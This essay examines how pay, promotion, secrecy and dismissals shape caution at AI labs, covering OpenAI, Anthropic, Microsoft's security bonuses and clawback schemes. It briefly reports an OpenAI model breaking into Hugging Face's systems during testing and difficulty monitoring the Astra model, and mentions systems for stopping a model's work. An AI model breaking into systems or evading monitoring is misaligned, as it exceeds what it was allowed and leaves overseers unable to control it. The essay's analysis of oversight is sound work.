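Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, warned that DeepMind's restrictions would hold back progress, and gave AlphaFold as her example. Slower progress on work of that kind would be a real loss, though people who think AI is advancing too quickly might welcome a slowdown overall. Her company builds an AI system for science, so she also has a business interest in free access to research.

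A six-month embargo delays competitors by six months at most, and by less if they make the same discovery themselves. Researchers also take what they know to their next employer. Shazeer, for example, left DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026. Departing employees can't lawfully hand over confidential documents, but they will remember which approaches failed. A quarter of DeepMind's departing researchers go to Anthropic, so ideas may spread between the leading labs almost as fast as before, while everyone else waits for publication.

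Secrecy can also keep safety methods from spreading. Safety research is hard to separate from capabilities research because some techniques make a model both safer and more capable, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. A lab that publishes such a technique helps other companies make safer models but gives up a commercial advantage. Labs also have good safety reasons not to publish some work; for example, a paper on how a lab defends its models against misuse could teach attackers to get around the defences.

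### Which safety work did labs publish?

Delaney and colleagues found 80 safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the topic it fitted best.

| Aim of the research | Papers |
|---|---|
| Make better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Understand what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Make models reliable on unusual inputs | 10 |
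| Test for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Study whether models seek power | 3 |
| Make models report their beliefs honestly | 3 |
| Design systems that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Remove a model's ability to do dangerous tasks | 2 |
| Build small examples of misbehaving models to study | 1 |
| Prevent harm when several AI systems interact | 0 |
| Limit the harm from a model that may resist its developer's aims | 0 |

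The researchers also asked what a company would gain from each topic. They considered the company's reputation, the regulations it has to follow and whether the work would make its products more useful. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it did well on usefulness because it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend people. It had the most papers of any topic, although that may partly be because the method was already mature enough to study.

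Delaney and colleagues expected that companies would still have little reason to study three of the topics: small examples of misbehaving models, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. They suggested that governments, charities or universities might need to fund this work. Because these topics served a company's commercial interests less, a lab researcher who chose one would have had less support, and perhaps more trouble getting computing power. Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the personal values of employees and executives, which can lead a company to do more safety work than its interests require.

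The count includes only published papers, so it misses safety work that a lab kept internal or described only in a blog post. It is also more than two years old, ending before DeepMind's stricter rules became public and before most of Anthropic's current employees joined. Priorities have shifted since then. The labs had published nothing on limiting the harm from a model that might resist its developer, but by late 2026 OpenAI was running systems that could stop a model's work automatically.

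### When a company or a model is the author

Researchers may get little personal credit for a published paper if its listed author is a company. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) named the company as its author and listed the contributors at the end, grouped by what they had done, so anyone who cites it credits OpenAI. Colleagues will know who did the difficult parts, but an outsider has to search the list or rely on a manager's reference, which gives the employer more control over each person's reputation.

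Structural genomics groups that contributed to the Protein Data Bank offer a rough comparison. They listed the group's name last among the authors, where the lead scientist's name would normally go, and their scientists seemed to care least about being first. Sharing credit this way may have eased the pressure to hurry, though their public funding and their mission probably mattered more.

Naming an AI model as the author moves credit even further from the staff, and the company has a commercial reason to do it because it advertises a product. People may still have chosen the problem, guided the model and checked its answer. Checking is the most likely of these to suffer, because someone who signs a paper risks embarrassment if it turns out to be wrong, while a model has no career to protect. A lab could keep that pressure on its staff by naming the people who checked the result, which would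 also give them some credit for careful work.

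## What happens to employees who argue for delay?

Employees who ask a company to wait stand out, because they are telling colleagues that their work isn't ready, and those colleagues may lose a launch as a result. Two groups of researchers have interviewed people who gave this sort of advice. Most of the interviewees worked on "responsible AI" at technology companies and looked for problems such as racial bias in products. Neither study focused on frontier labs or catastrophic risks.

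### Interviews with ethics staff

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, most of them current or former ethics staff. Their companies had from about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. Colleagues were usually friendly to ethics staff until their advice threatened a launch date. Product managers controlled the time and money needed for a fix, and senior leaders had often set the date to beat investors' expectations. One woman, whom the researchers call Sam, said nobody was hostile to her suggestions, but teams told her they had no time and had to launch.

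Ethics staff often joined a project only after the team had trained its model. By then almost any serious criticism meant delay, whereas advice at the design stage could have changed the product without moving the launch date. A lab that calls in its risk evaluators a week before launch will make them look obstructive, however reasonable they are.

Companies also judged teams by figures such as revenue and monthly users, which ethics work seldom improved. James, an intern at a company that made its money from users' attention, was assigned to look for proof that leaving the platform alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw anyone find such proof. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer with no usable measure of caution can't reward it. James's employer expected its cautious staff to supply that measure themselves.

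Few ethics staff could order a change, so they relied on allies, but frequent reorganisations moved those allies elsewhere. James, for example, had three bosses in three months. An interviewee called Kate avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product. Her approach may well have worked, but managers who see only better products have no reason to reward anyone for caution.

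Ali and colleagues conclude that people who pursued ethical concerns risked their chances of promotion, because managers judged them by launches and metrics. Sam, an interviewee, thought it was risky to argue loudly for slowing down. Another interviewee, Dave, left the company where he had started the AI ethics work. He expected to find a serious problem close to a launch one day and have to report it without any protection. Many interviewees thought people from marginalised backgrounds were at greater risk, and mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines.

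These accounts mostly describe risks that people felt. The researchers didn't track anyone's pay or promotions. They approached more than 150 people for 25 interviews, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. If frightened employees were the most likely to refuse, the interviews understate how much risk employees feel. But contented employees may have had less reason to take part, which would have the opposite effect.

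For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them did their responsible AI work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting this work into their performance reviews. Some had investigated possible bias in models about to go into use, and Rakova and colleagues write that they sometimes risked their own career progression by doing so. Several people said that managers listened to them because they were senior. A data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical concerns but found it hard to get managers and the team to talk to each other.

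Staff at a few organisations said their employers did better, making responsible AI an official, paid part of the job and rewarding people for taking risks for the public good. So a technology company can reward this work if its leaders want to.

The more recent interviews with product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* suggest the same thing, but nobody seems to have published a comparable study, or a staff survey, of risk evaluators at frontier labs. These evaluators' position differs in at least one respect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have formal safety reviews for major releases, while only a small minority of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described a mandatory review. Most of the evidence about the labs comes from individual cases.

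### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up the team.

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune*, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never come close to receiving its 20 percent of computing power and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors.

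Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. In August 2024, after US senators asked about the promise, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company. That is probably easier to keep than the original promise, because it can include safeguards on ordinary products. The original promise also ran over four years, so OpenAI could argue that it still had time. But it is hard to see why OpenAI would have refused requests from a team it had made such a promise to.

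A shortage of computing power can harm careers even when no manager punishes anyone. The dispute did little harm to Leike's own career, but the researchers who stayed at OpenAI lost the manager who had been asking for processors on their behalf.

### A week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the *Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. A spokesperson said that OpenAI hadn't cut corners but that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week was enough to finish the tests, but that the schedule had been too tight and the company was rethinking its approach.

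The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that staff had nine days to run more tests than they had planned, worked up to 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check the results. People familiar with the project told the newspaper that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's published assessment, from August 2024, put the model's persuasiveness just inside the "medium" category, a level at which its rules still allowed release.

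These reports describe a tight deadline but no punishment. The testers seem to have coped by working longer hours, as Repenning and Sterman's factory teams did. OpenAI reportedly wanted to launch before Google's event, so competition explains the date better than anyone's hopes of promotion do. Career incentives might explain why employees went along with the deadline, but we don't know who objected or how their managers treated them afterwards.

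### "Pacing the Frontier"

By 2026, lab employees were arguing for caution together and in public. "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. It had 1,134 signers on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later.

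Signing the letter was hardly an act of rebellion, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI responded that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to help develop the tools for doing so.

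Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to a copy of the list posted on GitHub as *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). An Anthropic engineer had little to fear from the company for signing a statement that Amodei had signed. But some of the anonymous signers may have worked for less sympathetic managers, and others may have worried about future employers or online abuse.

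Many signers own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, which suggests that financial interest doesn't fully determine what lab employees say. But they were asking for tools to use later, if at all, and their signatures didn't delay any model. A slowdown across all labs would also cost a shareholder less than a delay at their lab alone.

In the following weeks, OpenAI paused parts of its work on its newest model, Astra. That may have been the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model because of cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared more powerful than its best existing one, but it wasn't slowing development in general, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Neither company stopped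 development, as Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The break-in at Hugging Face happened before the statement appeared, so OpenAI might well have paused anyway.

There is no public record of a company disciplining anyone for signing, or promoting anyone for it. Amodei and Pachocki kept their jobs.

### Researchers with bargaining power

In September some employees went further. Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety at OpenAI, posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day his colleague Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). Several Anthropic employees publicly endorsed the warnings of Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the company.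 Senior people made similar statements. Pachocki wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) attributes much of this freedom to the shortage of top researchers. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety to keep these researchers.

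Researchers and other employees said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

An OpenAI spokesperson welcomed the internal debate but said the company ultimately based its policies on what it saw in its own technology. People close to the labs also told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now thought inevitable. Employees who claim a victory may exaggerate their influence, and companies have reason to understate it.

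These were all decisions about politics, and none delayed a model's release. A lab can cancel a donation without losing customers or falling behind a rival. An evaluator who wants two more weeks of testing is asking the lab to risk both, usually with less bargaining power.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to examine it.

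A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. They wrote that Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July statement made popular, and that 394 OpenAI employees had signed that statement. They said they had acted within the company's norms at the time, and that OpenAI had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on. They also denied leaking a story about how hard it was to monitor Astra.

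Each of them described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, as Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she was dismissed for reading an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

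OpenAI told NPR in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) that the three employees had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators. "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," a research leader wrote in an internal memo. The company said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors at OpenAI. In a public statement in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said it had acted only after a thorough investigation.

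It's hard to judge between these accounts, because OpenAI hasn't said publicly what the violations were and the three have their reputations to defend. Korbak and Balesni had criticised the industry in public for weeks before they lost their jobs, and other outspoken employees kept theirs, so speaking out can't have been enough to get someone dismissed. The three also don't claim to have lost their jobs for trying to delay a particular model. But two of them had helped to investigate OpenAI's most embarrassing accident, and the company removed all three at once.

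OpenAI had been through a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless document with outside researchers for comments, and that he was really fired for a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI said his concerns hadn't led to his dismissal. Safety staff consult outsiders more than most employees do, so they may break information rules more often. But a company that wanted to remove a critic could also use those rules as an excuse, and the public record would look much the same either way.

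The dismissals could make colleagues more cautious about speaking whichever account is true. Employees will be careful about what they send to outside evaluators if they believe OpenAI, and may stop talking to evaluators altogether if they believe the three who were dismissed. Korbak and colleagues say that people still at the company are afraid to speak. They are more likely to have heard from frightened former colleagues than from unworried ones, but the fear is plausible because the company has given staff no public example of what went wrong.

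### The November warnings

More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (24 November 2026). They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Insiders also debated keeping future models for internal use only. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would choose profits over safety.

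OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training of a recent model to do more security work.

Two dozen people is a lot for a news report, but Anthropic alone employs more than 5,000, and worried staff are the most likely to talk. Their concern is consistent with what Pachocki and Amodei have said in public, which makes it more credible. Employees who ask for delay can now also quote these statements from their own company's leaders.

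Most of the employees who spoke out in September used their names, while Mills's sources did not. The October dismissals may have made people more careful, but Mills's sources were describing confidential models and would probably have wanted anonymity anyway.

### The people outsiders don't hear from

Outsiders learn much of what they know about dissent from people who have resigned. In one week of February 2026, an Anthropic researcher announced he was leaving, partly to write poetry, and an OpenAI researcher left over ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026). People who leave are usually unhappier than those who stay, so their experience may not be typical.

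Suppose that in one year, 100 employees at a lab each ask for more time. Managers agree to 60 of the requests, and two of the 40 employees they refuse resign publicly. Outsiders hear of only those two requests. If managers had agreed to only ten requests and two of the other 90 employees had resigned publicly, outsiders would have heard the same thing.

Successful requests for delay attract little attention because a company rarely announces that it nearly released an unsafe model. OpenAI did not confirm that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra until a newspaper reported the cancellation. Public resignations therefore make labs look less willing to wait than they are.

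Some of the worst treatment may stay hidden. An employee who misses a promotion after asking for delay, and decides to stay, has good reason to keep quiet about it, and someone who has signed a non-disparagement agreement may have to. Others never ask for delay because they have seen how managers treated a colleague who did, and outsiders can't tell them apart from employees who have no worries.

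Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and Kokotajlo expected to lose his OpenAI ones, so career incentives don't decide what everyone does. They could still strongly affect most people. Thousands work at these companies, and we couldn't infer from a few dozen exceptions how the rest behave when a manager asks whether a model is ready.

The exceptions may also be the people with the least to lose. A researcher whom other labs want to hire can risk annoying a manager, because they could be in a new job within weeks, as Leike was. The interviews with ethics staff fit this idea. Rakova and colleagues found that seniority helped people get a hearing, and Dave complained that the employees who had to deliver bad news were often too junior to make the decision. If this holds at frontier labs, how openly famous researchers speak is a poor guide to what a junior risk evaluator can safely say.

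Being well known did not protect the three employees OpenAI dismissed, however. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the three had started a widely supported paper on monitoring how models reason. Their reputations should help them find new jobs.

The bargaining power Curi describes belongs mainly to people who make models more capable, because a lab that loses one of them may fall behind its rivals. Losing a safety researcher doesn't stop a lab from launching on time. The employees who can most safely argue for delay may therefore be those whose own projects would be delayed.

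## Can pay and performance reviews be made to reward caution?

A lab that wants its staff to be more careful could try tying pay and promotion to care. No frontier lab has published results from a serious attempt, but Microsoft has done something similar with cybersecurity. The comparison is useful because security work, like caution at an AI lab, delays launches and tends to go unnoticed when it succeeds.

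### Microsoft's security criterion

A Chinese hacking group is believed to have broken into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations in 2023 through Microsoft's email service. Russian hackers later got into the email accounts of Microsoft executives. In April 2024 a US government review board called the company's security culture "inadequate", GeekWire reported. The following month the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security if it conflicted with another priority, even when that delayed new features.

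Microsoft also announced that month that it would tie part of senior leaders' pay to progress towards security targets. Its *Security above all else* listed dozens of them, such as keeping security logs for at least two years and protecting every user account with sign-in credentials that a fake website can't steal. Senior leaders were to review progress every week and the board every quarter.

Microsoft made security one of three categories in the individual-performance part of each leader's cash bonus. The board's independent directors scored Nadella, and its compensation committee scored the other top executives, according to Microsoft's *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025), an annual document for shareholders. For the year to June 2025, Nadella received 140 percent of target for security, out of a possible 200, which was his lowest score in the three categories. The directors credited him with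 devoting the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the security programme, making measurable progress in all six of its areas, and helping more than 700 rural American hospitals. Most of these reasons describe effort, and the directors did not say how many attacks had succeeded.

The money at stake was small beside the rest of Nadella's pay. A tenth of his target cash bonus, or $750,000, depended on security, and his score of 140 percent raised that to $1.05 million. His total pay that year was $96.4 million, so a score of zero would have cost him about 1 percent of it. Most of his pay came in shares, and the size of that award depended on revenue growth and shareholder returns, with no separate measure of security. A year earlier, at Nadella's own request, the board had cut his cash bonus roughly in half, to about $5.2 million, because of the breaches, though his total pay still rose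 to about $79 million.

Ordinary employees came under the new rule in August 2024. Each set a security priority and discussed it with their manager at regular reviews, usually two or three times a year. Part of the priority was the same for everyone, and employees could add a part that suited their own job. They had to answer the question "What impact did your actions have in contributing to a more secure Microsoft?" Their answers were to be "a key input" when managers recommended rewards, according to a company document quoted in Slashdot's *Every Microsoft Employee Is Now Being Judged on Their Security Work*. Microsoft didn't specify how much the answers could affect pay, and the managers who judged them also wanted the employees' next features finished.

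Microsoft has since reported that by July 2026 the stronger sign-in method covered 99.97 percent of user and device combinations, and that it had removed 1.4 million unused apps, up from 730,000 when it announced the pay change. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that more than 99 percent of full-time employees had completed compulsory training. These improvements matter because hackers often get in through forgotten apps and stolen passwords. But while Microsoft was changing its reviews, it was also assigning thousands of engineers to security and appointing a deputy security chief for each product group. The engineers alone might have produced the same figures. The figures also don't measure how often attackers succeeded. In July 2025, weeks after the end of the year for which Nadella scored 140 percent, hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software to break into hundreds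 of organisations.

An episode from 2025 suggests that the security criterion didn't always stop Microsoft from putting a deadline first. The company quickly added a coding model from Elon Musk's xAI to GitHub Copilot. An employee told The Verge that the model was "pushed out with a rushed security review" and against the engineers' wishes, according to *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*, a newsletter reposted by Digitpatrox. This is one anonymous account, but it describes the kind of choice the new reviews were supposed to influence, and every engineer involved had a security priority on file at the time.

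The rule for employees survives in a weaker form. In November 2025 Microsoft dropped the questions about security and diversity from its reviews and asked staff to describe their results, setbacks and goals instead. At least one goal must still concern security. People Matters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that security was the only required priority left. Nadella still called it a core priority in February 2026, when he announced a new head of security in *Updates in two of our core priorities*. It is less clear what has happened to the executives' criterion. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* that Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026 and that weak Xbox revenue pulled down his cash bonus. It is hard to tell whether security affected his pay.

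An AI lab could easily copy Microsoft's rule for employees by requiring everyone to have one safety goal, but the targets would be harder to copy. Security experts agree on many good habits, so Microsoft can count the accounts that follow them. Nobody can yet list all the ways a powerful model might misbehave, so a lab can't report what percentage of them it has dealt with.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

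Employees' shares still give them a financial stake in the lab even if performance reviews reward caution. In 2024 Adam Scholl, who writes about AI risk, proposed that labs pay their risk evaluators only in cash. He argued that people whose job is to warn of danger shouldn't stand to lose a fortune in shares by doing so. Paying them in cash would remove this conflict of interest without requiring the lab to measure anyone's caution.

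One objection was cost. A person who replied to Scholl estimated that mid-level researchers at the largest labs earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 such people would cost roughly $600 million a year. Others answered that only a small fraction of the staff evaluate risk. Anthropic's share-based pay in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $830,000 a year per employee. Paying 100 evaluators that amount in cash would cost $83 million, or a little over 1 percent of what the company spends on its staff. A lab could easily afford this, but it would find it much harder to take equity away from all technical and policy staff, as another participant would have preferred.

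Cash could also leave evaluators poorer than their colleagues. Someone who took $800,000 in cash instead of shares that then tripled would end up $1.6 million behind. If this happened often, ambitious people would avoid the job, and the lab's evaluators would be less conflicted but also less capable. The lab could offer extra cash to make up for the gains they might miss, but it would have to fix the amount in advance, because a top-up that rose with the share price would recreate the conflict of interest. Some people would accept less anyway, since shares can fall, as Anthropic's did within days of its listing, and an evaluator with a family may prefer money that is certain.

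The lab would also need a rule about which shares evaluators may own. Anyone can now buy Anthropic shares on the stock market, and a researcher who becomes an evaluator may already hold millions of dollars' worth. US rules bar accountants from owning shares in the companies they audit, and a lab could adopt the same rule for evaluators. It would also have to cover shares in rival labs, since an evaluator who owns shares in OpenAI might profit from a delay at Anthropic. The rule would inconvenience people who move often between research and evaluation, and some would avoid evaluation work because of it. Evaluators who planned to return to research would still have a reason to please their future managers.

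The most discussed objection was that shares make an evaluator's warning more believable. Someone who says "wait" and loses $300,000 by it must mean it. Colleagues may also trust an evaluator who owns the same shares as they do, and resent one who seems to belong to a separate camp of safety people. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 models have a serious fault. Evaluators with shares warn about 60 of these and 9 of the 900 sound models. Evaluators paid in cash have less to lose, so they warn about 90 of the faulty models and 45 of the sound ones.

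| How the lab pays evaluators | Alarms | Alarms that are right | Serious faults that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 69 | 87% | 40 |
| Cash | 135 | 67% | 10 |

Whether cash is better depends on how the lab treats warnings. If the lab investigates every alarm, cash is better because it brings 30 more faults to light. If executives act only when they are at least 80 percent sure, they will ignore the evaluators paid in cash and miss all 100 faults. A critic of the signalling argument replied that a company that heeds warnings only when they cost the evaluator money already has a broken system for managing risk, and should decide beforehand what it will do at each level of risk. The person who made the argument agreed but doubted that real companies would work so well, and still thought labs should pay evaluators in cash.

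A more important question is whether evaluators are the problem at all. The executives who can overrule them have far more money at stake in a delay, and paying evaluators in cash doesn't change the executives' motive. Cash pay would help most where an evaluator can soften a finding before any executive sees it, because executives can't act on a fault they never hear about.

Other participants suggested more exotic schemes. One was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, then award them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without savings, and people who work without pay usually depend on money from others, who may have their own interests. Another was a form of equity that pays out only if AI safely brings the world enormous benefits. Employees who held it would want the technology to go well as much as they wanted it to arrive soon. But it would be hard to find someone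 everybody trusted to decide, perhaps decades later, whether AI had met that condition.

No lab appears to have adopted Scholl's proposal. When he made it, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were all advertising safety jobs that came with equity. Anthropic applies the same principle to the trustees who choose most of its board, requiring them to have no financial interest in the company, but these trustees don't test models.

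The best evidence that changing how people are paid might encourage caution comes from pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) describes an experiment in which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't credit the fixed fee alone. The result also may not apply to a lab's own evaluators, who, unlike these outside auditors, would still have a boss at the lab.

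### Paying bonuses late and taking them back

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks paid large annual bonuses on profits that later turned into losses, and the bankers kept the money. In 2009 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, issued standards calling on large banks to hold back 40 to 60 percent of the bonuses of their senior staff and main risk-takers for at least three years. The banks should also pay at least half of each bonus in shares or something similar.

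European Union law made these standards binding and later lengthened the usual delay to at least four years. Britain went further by requiring banks, from 2015, to be able to reclaim a bonus for seven years after awarding it. It later made the most senior managers wait up to seven years for the last instalment. In October 2025 British regulators shortened that wait to four years, partly to make London more attractive to banks. The US Congress asked for rules on bankers' bonuses in 2010, but regulators had not completed them fifteen years later.

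Deferral means holding back a bonus, and clawback means demanding it back after payment. Deferral is easier to enforce because a bank can cancel a bonus it still holds, while an employee may already have spent one that was paid. Clawback has since spread beyond banking. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover executives' excess bonuses when the company has to correct its accounts. This rule presumably now covers Anthropic, but it applies to false accounts, not dangerous products. Microsoft's own policy also covers misconduct.

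Experiments suggest that the threat of losing a bonus can reduce risk-taking, within limits. *How do bonus cap and clawback affect risk and effort choice?* (2018), by Qun Harris, Analise Mercieca and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which 253 participants chose between safer and riskier projects. People took less risk when they could lose their bonus after a bad result than when they simply received a share of the gains. The effect weakened when they had to reach a demanding target to earn any bonus. An AI lab employee who must meet a launch date is in much the same position, so a lab that deferred bonuses but kept the date might see little change.

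A reward for being careful can also motivate people less if they have to wait for it. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (2015), Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper describe paying Indian loan officers to judge real loan applications whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Officers examined applications more carefully when they earned money for good loans and lost it for bad ones, but delaying the payment by three months weakened this effect. If a three-month delay matters this way, a bonus due in four years may do little to make an evaluator more careful.

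Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp use economic theory in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (2022) to show that requiring a moderate delay in pay can lead managers to put more effort into controlling risk, but requiring a very long one backfires. Most people value money less the longer they have to wait for it, so a long delay makes incentives expensive for the employer, which then offers weaker ones.

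Executives can also get around a clawback. Lilian Chan, Kevin Chen and colleagues studied American companies that had voluntarily adopted clawbacks in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (2015). Executives relied less on accounting tricks, which could trigger a clawback, and more on business decisions that raised short-term profits without that risk, such as cutting research. Their companies' results improved for a while, then got worse after about three years.

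Whether a bonus clawback rewards caution at an AI lab depends on how soon harm comes to light. Suppose a manager gets a $500,000 bonus for launching a model on time, or $450,000 for launching it three months later with every fault fixed. Without a clawback, the manager always earns more by launching on time. If the lab can take back the whole bonus when the model causes serious harm within a set period, the manager earns more on average by waiting only if the chance of losing the bonus is above 10 percent. If half of all serious harms appear after that period, the chance of serious harm must be above 20 percent for waiting to pay more.

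A lab could improve these odds by extending the period or, more simply, by reducing the reward for launching on time. If the manager earned $495,000 for launching late, they would wait once the chance of losing the bonus passed 1 percent.

Some harms from AI appear quickly. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing, and the company knew about it long before any annual bonus would have been due. Other harms may take years, or involve so many models and companies that nobody can trace them to one decision. The worst harms would be too large for any bonus to matter. Taking back $500,000 from someone who helped to cause a catastrophe would compensate nobody, and the lab might no longer exist to reclaim it. Jacob Coxon says many of his former colleagues believe that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People who believe that would hardly be influenced by the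 risk of losing a payment in 2033.

Deferred pay can therefore do more when it is tied to the events that come before a disaster. A lab could cancel a bonus when someone skips a required test, hides a bad result or ignores an alarm, whether or not any harm follows. It would find out about many of these lapses within months. Employees would also know they could keep their money by following the rules, whereas a penalty tied to harm could fall on someone who did everything properly but was unlucky.

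Deferred bonuses are also less effective when researchers change jobs. A lab hiring a rival's researcher would probably replace any deferred bonus, as it might replace unvested shares, and the researcher would then escape the consequences of their earlier work. Britain dealt with this problem in banking by letting the former employer ask for cuts to the replacement award. AI labs have no common regulator that could make them cooperate like this.

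Deferred pay also gives a company power over people who might criticise it. OpenAI's old exit agreement showed how much pressure an employer can apply when it can cancel money staff thought they had earned. A lab with a vague clawback rule could treat a public warning as misconduct and take back four years of bonuses. To protect dissenters, a rule would have to list the acts that trigger it, exclude good-faith warnings, and leave the decision to someone other than the executives the employee might criticise. The European Union, in its code of practice, asks AI companies to avoid incentives for excessive risk-taking, but a badly written clawback could discourage employees from reporting it.

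### How staff could game a reward for caution

A company can score well on any measure of caution while doing poor work. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year for safety by its own statistical measures, which tracked how often incidents happened and how serious they could have been. It paid its executives safety bonuses, which they gave to a fund for the victims' families after an outcry.

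Rewarding good outcomes fails at a lab mainly because serious harm is rare. If an evaluator carelessly approves 20 models, each with a 1 in 50 chance of causing serious harm, there is a 67 percent chance that none of them does. About two out of three careless evaluators would therefore have the same clean record as a careful one, and the lab would reward them equally. Penalties for incidents also give people a reason to hide small ones, which are often the best warning of a large one.

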